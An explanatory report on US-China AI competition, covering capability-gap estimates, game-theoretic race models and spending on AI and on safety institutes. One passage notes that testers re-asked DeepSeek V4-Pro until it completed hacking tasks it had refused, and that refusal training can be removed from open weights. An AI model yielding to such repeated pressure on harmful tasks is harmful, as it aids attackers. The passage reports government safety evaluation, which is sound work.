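# State competition in artificial intelligence and its effect on security

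## The competitors, and what "security" means here

States compete in artificial intelligence (AI) by trying to build stronger AI systems than their rivals or to put such systems to use sooner. The main competitors are the United States and China. Officials and commentators usually call the contest the AI race, though scholars dispute whether it is one. Advocates of speed argue that the country that falls behind will lose economic and military power to the other. Critics answer that governments and companies in a hurry are tempted to neglect protecting AI systems against theft, misuse and loss of control.

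Companies build most of the AI systems. The leading American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. On the Chinese side, The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) names Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Governments fund, buy from and regulate their own companies, and try to hold back their rivals' companies. Washington tries to hold back Chinese companies mainly through export controls, the rules on which goods and technology may go to which countries.

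A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The leading US developers keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access, while several leading Chinese developers publish theirs. Anyone can download one of these open-weight models, change it and run it on their own machines.

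### What the two countries compete over

Members of the Trump administration tend to speak of a single contest with a single winner. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said, "The U.S. cannot lose to China in the AI arms race," in a clip from *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), a podcast episode from the Washington think tank Brookings. But Kahl and Mitre, two American defence specialists, count five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*.

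The first race Kahl and Mitre describe is the race to innovate, whose prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could outthink the smartest humans. They think the United States has a narrow and fragile lead in it. The second is the race to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, where they think China has a structural advantage because the state obliges civilian firms to share technology with the military. The third is the race to spread AI through the economy, and the fourth is the race to supply other countries with chips, data centres, models and technical standards. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, judged the supply race by market share, saying that America has won if 80 percent of the world uses American technology. The fifth, the "race to the bottom", is the danger that both sides cut corners on safety as they compete,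 making misuse, accidental military escalation or loss of control more likely.

The two governments weigh these differently. On the Brookings podcast, the China specialist Kyle Chan described American developers as fixed on AGI and Chinese policymakers as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". Chinese policymakers, he said, want AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and care less about who first builds a system that matches human thought. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, go further and argue that use across the economy will decide the contest, with China perhaps years ahead. They note that China now deploys more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and operates 18 fully automated port terminals, while only 40 percent of US and European firms have adopted AI. The comparison is loose, since it sets Chinese factory automation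 beside Western office software. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people who claim a Chinese advantage often mistake ambitions for achievements and single examples for the general picture.

A government's belief about which race it is in affects how much it thinks caution will set it back. If the winner is whoever first builds a much stronger model, time spent testing is lost. If the winner is whoever gets AI into the most hospitals and factories, testing may help, because people adopt what they trust. Klaassen and McDonald make this second argument, citing a survey in which 72 percent of people in China said they trust AI, against 32 percent in the United States. But they attribute the Chinese figure to decades in which new technology visibly improved daily life, so it isn't evidence that stricter testing would raise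 trust in the United States.

### How far apart the models are

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in a September 2026 essay that Qian quotes that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects that have not slowed would otherwise pass them. It therefore matters to the safety debate whether the best US models are two months or nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

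Three bodies publish estimates, in months, of how far some AI models lag behind others. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a government office that was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also a government body renamed in 2025, reported on cyberattack skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI later made a similar estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

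| Source and date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, models up to December 2025 | Best Chinese against best US models, general index | 7 months on average since 2023 (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against the US frontier, five fields | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 against closed models, cyber index only | 6 to 7 months |

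A lag in months is the time between the release of a US model and the release of a Chinese model with about the same score. For instance, OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, scored 144.9 on the Epoch AI index. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released almost seven months later in November, scored 145.1. The margins of error on both scores are about two points either way, so a single pair of models gives only a rough estimate of the lag.

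CAISI used a method from school examinations, item response theory, which estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

CAISI estimated models' capability and tasks' difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), giving equal weight to cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then drew one trend line through the leading US models and another through the Chinese ones. The lines were about eight months apart.

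DeepSeek's own figures had put its model only about two months behind. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a private software test built by CAISI, they scored 44 and 78. CAISI had committed to its list of tests beforehand, which counters the suspicion that it picked tests on which DeepSeek did badly. CAISI is still an interested party, because its parent agency, NIST, requires it to assess the state of international AI competition and calls it a key element in efforts to advance American leadership in AI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one.

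The British results look better for the Chinese models, but they cover only one skill. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from technical novice to expert level, and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a US model four months older. It also tested the models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on this test as a model almost seven months older. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. It warned that the narrower gap did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that two closed US models had made in April 2026.

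*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) soon gave reason for that caution. The two institutes ran Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model, on the simulated network, where it reached step 17 on average, while the strongest US models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 flaws in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the leading US models did so on an average of 20.

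Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), however, reports that the gap between the top US and Chinese models has closed "almost completely", and The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7 percent. In October 2026 analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence calculated a gap of 3 percent from scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench benchmark, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. These figures are consistent with a lag of several months because they measure points on a test, and when all the strong models score near the top, months of progress can raise a score by only a point or two. In CAISI's tests DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 by three points on one mathematics competition and by 33 on a test of abstract reasoning.

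China's lag is also distinct from that of open-weight models in general. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, got 4.4 months from another data set. The two lags are closely related because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but neither calculation sorts models by country.

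The latest scores on the Artificial Analysis index, from 27 November 2026, suggest a wider gap, with the best US model at 65 and the best Chinese model at 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the lag at up to nine months. Part of the increase comes from a revision of the index's tests. In August, before the revision, only three points separated GLM-5.3 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The nine-month figure is also a forecast, which assumes that Chinese developers will find it harder to get chips and to practise distillation (training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities).

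The estimates support a US lead of roughly half a year to nine months in general ability. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that Sacks gave the same range in June 2026. There is no similar agreement on what policy should follow from it. After Kimi K3 came out in July, Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI with excessive regulation, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* recounts. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would permit a slowdown, nobody had a clear answer.

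### National security and the security of AI systems

National security is the protection of a state against rivals and attackers, and governments decide what serves it. A stronger army may serve it, and so may a larger share of the world's chip market if a government thinks dependence on foreign chips is dangerous. Measures that protect one state can alarm another and provoke a response, a pattern political scientists call the security dilemma.

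Security and safety work is a narrower term that covers everything people do to prevent the theft, subversion, misuse or failure of an AI system, or the loss of control over it. It includes information security, which protects models, data and computers against thieves and intruders, and AI safety, which prevents harm from misuse, malfunction and systems that escape human control. A laboratory can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, it may guard its weights well but sell access to a model that helps customers hack hospitals.

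Open-weight release shows how national security and security work can diverge. A government that wants the rest of the world to build on its country's technology, as it should by Sacks's 80 percent standard, has good reason to welcome free, downloadable models from its own companies. Foreign firms can run them cheaply and without fear that a supplier will cut them off. On the Brookings podcast, the former White House official R. David Edelman compared the Chinese approach to China's earlier success in 5G mobile networks.

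Releasing a model's weights makes security and safety work harder. The weights are no longer secret, and the developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban a user or withdraw the model. UK AISI notes that people with the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro declined some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers asked again until it complied. Criminals can use such a model against the country that released it as readily as against any other. UK AISI also lists real benefits, including private hosting and safety research that needs access to the weights, so a government could weigh all this and still choose release, trading one kind of security for another.

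### What would count as an afterthought

The complaint that governments treat security as an afterthought is easy to make and hard to test. Five signs make it possible to check.

- Security and safety work receives a small or falling share of the money. The share matters more than the sum, because a budget for testing can double while spending on larger models grows tenfold.
- Tests come after use has begun. Militaries call these checks test and evaluation, and their timing matters most before a step that nobody can reverse. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot launched the model, but four days before the date by which it planned to release the weights.
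- The person who may waive a requirement is the one who answers for speed. Every organisation needs exceptions. It makes a difference whether an independent official has to approve them, whether the reasons go on paper and whether the exception expires.
- The safeguard gives way when it collides with a deadline. There are cases on the other side. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In June 2026, while Silicon Valley was admiring the new GLM-5.2, the Trump administration was still debating how to release two Anthropic models over safety and national security concerns, as Axios reported.
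- Leaders speak of safeguards mainly as an obstacle. This is the weakest of the five, since politicians talk to please an audience and may fund in private what they mock in public.

A case could show all five and still not be the result of competition with another state. The test is whether the government would have made the same decision if the rival had not existed. Edelman doubts that the race drives most American policy. On the Brookings podcast he called it more of a rationalisation, "sort of a post facto", for things that officials wanted anyway, though he thought it was more firmly built into Chinese policy. A president who dislikes regulation would probably cut it even if China were not a rival, and a company may shorten its tests to beat another company in the same city.

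We cannot observe what would have happened without the rival, so any evidence that rivalry caused a decision has to be indirect. A document from before the decision that gives China as the reason is stronger evidence than a speech that does so afterwards. A sudden change of plan just after a Chinese release is some evidence that rivalry mattered, while a plan that officials had drafted years earlier is evidence against it. The test also applies to cautious decisions. Kahl and Mitre want stronger security at American laboratories because they fear Chinese espionage, so a government that followed their advice would be spending more on information security because of the race.

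## Why a race can lower safety: the formal models

Two governments can both want safe AI and still end up with less safety than either would choose. Political scientists described this pattern in arms races long before anyone applied it to AI, and later researchers turned it into mathematical models. Researchers can use these models to work out when a race would be dangerous, and therefore what evidence to look for, but not to prove that a race is under way.

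### The security dilemma and two games

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains the security dilemma by contrasting states with householders. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors. But when Britain built a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, it could also raid any other country's coast and cut off that country's trade. Other governments could not rely on Britain's good intentions, because no government can bind its successors.

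Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply the dilemma to the United States and China. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two sides may disagree about who is ahead. Some people also believe that the first country to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could dominate the rest. That belief gives each government a reason to fear the other's programme, even if that programme is defensive. The paper argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that American haste could provoke it to start.

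Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of the problem. In the tables below, each state either takes care or hurries. The first number in each cell is state A's result and the second is state B's, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing.

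| Stag hunt | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A hurries | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best result for each player is to hurry while the other takes care.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A hurries | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both games can end with both states hurrying, which is worse for both than if they had taken care, but the remedies differ. Suppose A thinks that B will take care with probability p, and treat the payoffs as amounts. In the stag hunt, taking care is worth 1 + 3p to A and hurrying is worth 2 + p, so A should take care if p is above one half. Inspections, open test results or a record of kept promises could be enough, because they raise p. In the prisoner's dilemma, taking care is worth 1 + 2p and hurrying is worth 2 + 2p. Hurrying is better by one point whatever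 A believes about B, so reassurance alone does not change A's choice. Either the payoffs have to change or the game has to be repeated, so that each state can respond to the other's hurrying by hurrying in the next round.

Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. If a state can survive a rival's cheating, it can wait and see. His example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." In terms of the table, the two camps disagreed about A's payoff when A takes care and B hurries.

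People can also overlook one of the possible outcomes. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both built, but did not mention the possibility that neither would. It concluded that Britain should build.

The AI race is a prisoner's dilemma if the winner will dominate the world, as an American official might expect. It is closer to a stag hunt if a hasty developer would lose control of its own system, because winning would then have no value. Much of the disagreement over whether to slow down is about which of these assumptions is right.

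### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that most later work starts from. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

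The winner then switches on its system, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone. A team gets 0 if there is a disaster, 1 if it wins safely, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. When e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e = 1, a rival's safe success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader would like to be as safe as possible without losing. If it chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by going just below s − D. The laggard then compares two payoffs:

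- overtaking, which is worth almost s − D;
- letting the leader win, which is worth (1 − e)s.

The laggard stays behind as long as s − D ≤ (1 − e)s. Subtracting (1 − e)s from both sides and adding D gives es ≤ D, or s ≤ D/e. The leader therefore chooses

s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula.

With a lead of D = 0.2 and enmity of e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.4 and the lead stays the same, the leader chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent. If the leader chose s = 0.6 in the second case, it would lose, because the laggard could overtake it at a safety level of about 0.4. Overtaking would be worth about 0.4 to the laggard, more than the 0.36 it would get by standing aside.

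The formula helps interpret the lead of roughly six to nine months that the United States seems to have over China. D is the lead divided by the time that complete safety would take. If full precautions took twelve months, a six-month lead would be D = 0.5. If they took four months, the same lead would be more than enough for complete safety. Amodei's claim that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead matches the case e = 1, where s equals D. With less enmity, the leader can spend more time on safety than the length of its lead, because the laggard would rather let it win than take the extra risk of overtaking.

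A simplified version of the model shows when the race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a stag hunt. Two equally capable teams each choose between complete safety and a rushed project that succeeds with probability h. If both are careful, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 1 − e/2. A team that rushes alone is sure to win and has an expected payoff of h. Against a careful rival, rushing therefore has the higher expected payoff when the risk of disaster, 1 − h, is less than e/2. This threshold is 50 percent at e = 1 and 20 percent at e = 0.4. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is below the threshold and a stag hunt when it is above.

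But Armstrong and colleagues let teams cut safety by any amount, so teams are again tempted to cut it. When two teams are evenly matched, either can win the race with a tiny cut that adds almost no risk. The rival responds with a tiny cut of its own, and the two continue until neither takes any precautions, as the formula implies when D = 0. This result depends on the higher score always winning, however small the margin.

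### How many teams, and what they know

Armstrong and colleagues also model races in which teams know only their own capability, or no team's capability, including their own. They assume that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. If μ is large, capability usually decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners on safety, but if μ is small, a team can win by taking risks.

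When teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also raises the risk of disaster if the team wins, which with n teams is an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), again capped at 1.

Their formulas for the three states of knowledge give the following chances of disaster.

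| Teams, enmity and μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, which is why Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. But extra teams reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high enough. With only that knowledge, just the weak teams take risks with safety, and the winner is less likely to be weak in a large field.

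Less intuitively, teams in this model are safest when they do not know where they stand, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners will help. Knowing about rivals can be more or less safe than knowing only about oneself, depending on enmity and μ, as the first and third rows show. When capabilities are public, the leader is tempted to cut corners if its lead is small but can take more care if its lead is large.

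Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. The team with the higher score no longer wins for certain. If kᵢ is state i's capability minus its safety level, its chance of winning is

exp(mkᵢ) / (exp(mkᵢ) + exp(mkⱼ)).

The number m measures how decisive a small advantage is. For a state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's, the chance of winning is 52 percent at m = 1, 62 percent at m = 5 and 99 percent at m = 50. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety level approaches D/e, so the later model reproduces the earlier result as an extreme case.

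Under most conditions risk rises with m. When m is low, a small cut in safety barely changes who wins, so states have little reason to make it. The warning about public knowledge of capabilities is also weaker when luck matters more. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with enmity at 0.9, such knowledge lowers risk when m is below about 6 and raises it above that. Openness can discourage weak laggards from taking risks with safety early in a technology's life, when nobody knows which research will pay off, but it can push states to race harder when the technology is nearly complete.

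They also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser runs dangerous tests as well, each state benefits less from its own caution, and both take less care. States can also differ in how much they mind a disaster. A careful state lowers its own safety level when it faces a careless one, so a democracy would take more risk racing an autocracy than racing another democracy.

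### When the laggard is the danger

In Armstrong's model, teams race once and cannot wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time. In each period, each state can use the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait until it has learned more. The race ends when one side wins or causes a disaster.

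Their first result is that a race can become safer as the laggard catches up, contrary to the idea that a close race is always the most dangerous. A state slightly behind an enemy may gamble on a technology it barely understands, since it has little other chance of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the risk falls. Catching up has this effect only when enmity is high and the laggard is capable enough to have a real chance. A laggard with little chance of winning gives up, and one that does not much mind losing waits. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace, in which runners far behind accept defeat while those a little way back are tempted to take a short cut.

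The second result is that safety research can make a disaster more likely. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both sides use their most powerful and most dangerous version at every stage if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard holds back. Above 20 percent, the leader holds back too, and if the laggard catches up, both use a safer version. A research team that lowered the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 percent could therefore raise the total risk over the whole race. Further improvement would eventually reduce the total risk again, because states already using the most dangerous version have no riskier one to switch to.

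Lower enmity never makes things worse in this model or in Armstrong's. But a wider gap between the competitors is always safer in Armstrong's known-capability race, while Stafford and colleagues find that having a capable enemy just behind can be the worst position. They warn against using this finding to justify helping or hindering either side, and think reducing enmity may do more good. Stafford and Trager's companion model in *The IAEA Solution* (2022) examines a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

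### Evidence from laboratories and history

The simple games have some experimental support. Jervis cites laboratory studies from the 1960s in which players of the prisoner's dilemma cooperated more when the payoffs made cooperation more attractive. The players were not governments, and their choices could not cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues present their model without an experiment or case study.

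Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate two of the cases with Cold War history. In one, a state knows its own strength, guesses at its rival's and wrongly believes that it is behind. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. In the other case, capabilities are public. After the world saw the Soviet Union launch Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, President Eisenhower, who had been content to let the American programme move slowly, made speed a priority.

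These cases show that beliefs about a rival changed the pace. They are weaker evidence about safety, because a country can build more missiles without building them carelessly. The atomic bomb is a better test. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans and British could see a way to build a weapon. The United States spent heavily on the project and later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a reaction could ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had examined this danger and calculated that it was improbable.

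The Manhattan Project hurried mainly because it feared a German bomb, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help build the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to make one. But Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become obvious. A race may cause an organisation to start hurrying, but a large one with a budget and a schedule can continue to hurry without a rival.

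### Where the assumptions may fail

All the race models assume that safety work slows development. This is plausible for a long test before release, but less so for work that makes a system reliable enough to sell. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that checking what AI systems have done is becoming a way of producing value, because customers will pay for results they can trust. But it also expects the cost of automating a task to fall much faster than the cost of checking the work, which depends on scarce human time. It then becomes rational for a company to deploy unchecked systems, even though society bears part of the risk. Ordinary market competition is enough to create this pressure, even without competition from China.

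A single number for safety also combines AI safety with information security. The formal models assume that a disaster harms both sides, but the theft of an AI model's weights helps the rival and reduces D in the formula. The same race could therefore lead a government to guard its AI models more closely and test them less.

The models also assume a single prize. Of the five AI races that Kahl and Mitre describe, the race to artificial general intelligence best fits that assumption. Selling chips and software abroad fits it poorly, since several countries can each hold a share of the market. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting over a new fighter jet or tank, even between bitter rivals, because coming second does so little harm. The case for a dangerous AI race depends on the belief that coming second would be a disaster, and specialists disagree about whether an AI lead would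 last long enough to make it one. The race narrative matters because states act on the enmity and decisiveness they perceive. When President Trump declares "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues quote him, he is claiming that both are high. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that unfounded hype about rapid progress could itself raise the risk. They gave language models as their example because experts thought human-level AI was decades away. According to Rendall and colleagues, many experts now expect it within ten years, which weakens that example.

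Stafford's and Emery-Xu's models treat each state as one player. In practice, American companies race one another, and the gap between the best two may be much smaller than the gap between either and the best Chinese developer. In Armstrong's model, if every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends only on the team in second place, so if the top two teams are both American, removing China would not change it. The American government could still raise safety by setting a minimum level for all its companies, but it would then have to decide how much of the lead over China to give up.

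### What real cases could show

Armstrong's model predicts that leaders will cut testing when they learn that a rival is close and restore it when their lead grows. If a government tightened its tests after a strong Chinese release, that would be evidence against the model. Stafford and colleagues' model predicts that the greatest risks will come from a capable country that is somewhat behind and regards its rival as an enemy, and that this country will grow more careful as it catches up.

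Beliefs about the prize should also affect how much risk officials accept. Those who talk of a single decisive victory are likely to accept more risk than those who want AI in hospitals and factories, even when both face the same rival. If the two groups treat safety alike, the race narrative probably affects safety less than its critics think.

The kind of safeguard a government drops first may be the most useful evidence of whether a race is lowering safety. A race gives a government reason to drop checks that delay a release but keep those that stop a rival from stealing the technology. If it weakens both, neglect or a general dislike of regulation is a better explanation than the race.

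A serious accident is another test, because it should make hurrying look riskier and so move states from a prisoner's dilemma towards a stag hunt, where it is in each state's interest to slow down if it trusts the other to do the same. If governments speed up after an accident, they either still think the risk is worth taking or don't trust their rival to hold back. Any offers they make of inspection and shared testing would help show which explanation is right, because such offers can solve the problem of trust but can't make losing the race less frightening.

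## Where governments and companies put the money

If competition makes security an afterthought, the effect may appear in budgets. The public figures are hard to compare because some are money companies have already spent, others are money a legislature has granted for a year, and many are only plans.

### Building AI

Most of the money is private. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and plan to spend $720 to $740 billion for the whole year. They spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported.

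Even totals for money already spent depend on the accounting. Fitzgerald counts over $515 billion for the first nine months of 2026. A Turkish finance site, in *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, counts $496.7 billion, up from $257.4 billion in the same months of 2025. Microsoft accounts for about two thirds of the gap between the two 2026 totals. The Turkish site counts $106 billion in Microsoft purchases of property and equipment, while UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026) reports the company's own total of $118.1 billion, which includes finance leases.

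Capital spending is a rough measure of investment in AI. It covers chips, servers, buildings, power and cooling, but it also includes Amazon's warehouses and the machines that run Facebook, and it leaves out researchers' salaries. The figures for the four companies also leave out other investors such as SpaceX, which now develops AI models too. SpaceX planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times.

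Planned spending is even higher. UDN reports that at the end of September Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, seven times what it had spent on capital goods since January. In January 2025 OpenAI, with the investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle, announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI.

Public programmes are much smaller. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into one AI platform for science. His order compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project but provided no funding, which only Congress can appropriate. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for AI in federally backed research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific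 research*). Total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027.

The Chinese state set up a 344 billion yuan fund for the chip industry in 2024 and a 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) national AI investment fund in January 2025. Both will pay out their capital over many years. Alibaba, the largest Chinese cloud company, said in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI equipment over three years, and later said it would spend more. Local governments and state banks also finance AI, so nobody has a reliable national total.

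The European Commission launched InvestAI in February 2025 with a target of €200 billion. Businesses and investors pledged three quarters of that, and €20 billion was for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models. Britain gave its AI plan £2 billion in the spending review of June 2025. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* lists a twentyfold expansion of the computing power available to researchers and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit. UKRI, which funds British research, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to the UK government. Some of this may overlap with the £2 billion, since UKRI carries out work for the ministry behind the plan.

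### Military AI

The Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. Its fiscal 2027 request was far larger. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that $54.6 billion would go to one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which had received $225.9 million the year before.

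Breaking Defense (2026) calculates an increase of 24,070 percent, which is arithmetically correct but exaggerates the growth. The Pentagon told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion covers all its unmanned efforts, including purchases, upkeep and training, which it was bringing under common oversight for the first time. That is about four times the previous year's $13.4 billion, though the two totals may not cover the same programmes. The $53.6 billion also includes the full cost of drone airframes and engines, so it does not measure funding for AI alone.

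The Pentagon did not yet have the money. Only $1 billion of DAWG's share was in the base budget, according to Breaking Defense. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Pentagon hopes to obtain $350 billion through reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget laws, and the rest of DAWG's share seems to depend on that money.

### Security and safety work

The testing institutes have budgets in the tens of millions of dollars. For fiscal 2026, Congress set aside $55 million for AI at NIST, the parent agency of CAISI. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts CAISI's share at $10 million, though Federal Budget IQ quotes the wording as "up to" $10 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million.

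The administration wants to raise CAISI's funding from a base of $11 million to $27 million and add 34 posts, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives a total of $28 million, an increase of $17 million. AI is the only field in which NIST requested an increase beyond inflation. The agency's overall budget would fall from $1.85 billion to $854 million, although two thirds of the drop comes from the end of one-off projects that members of Congress had added. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

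UK AISI is larger. Its parent ministry planned to give it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, though HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for this. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years when it opened in 2024.

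Little is known about how much the companies spend on security and safety. The four large ones do not give a figure for this work in their accounts, and much of it is done within other jobs, such as when an engineer designs a data centre to keep intruders out. The nearest thing to a published share is OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to give a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling superintelligent systems. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the research team never received that much.

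| Item | Sum | Status | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Building AI** | | | | |
| Four US companies, January to September 2026 | $497–515 billion | Spent | Chips, buildings and other fixed assets, whether for AI or not | *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar!*; Fitzgerald |
| The same four, all of 2026 | $720–740 billion | Planned | The same | Fitzgerald |
| Stargate, January 2025 | $500 billion over four years | Announced | Data centres for OpenAI | OpenAI |
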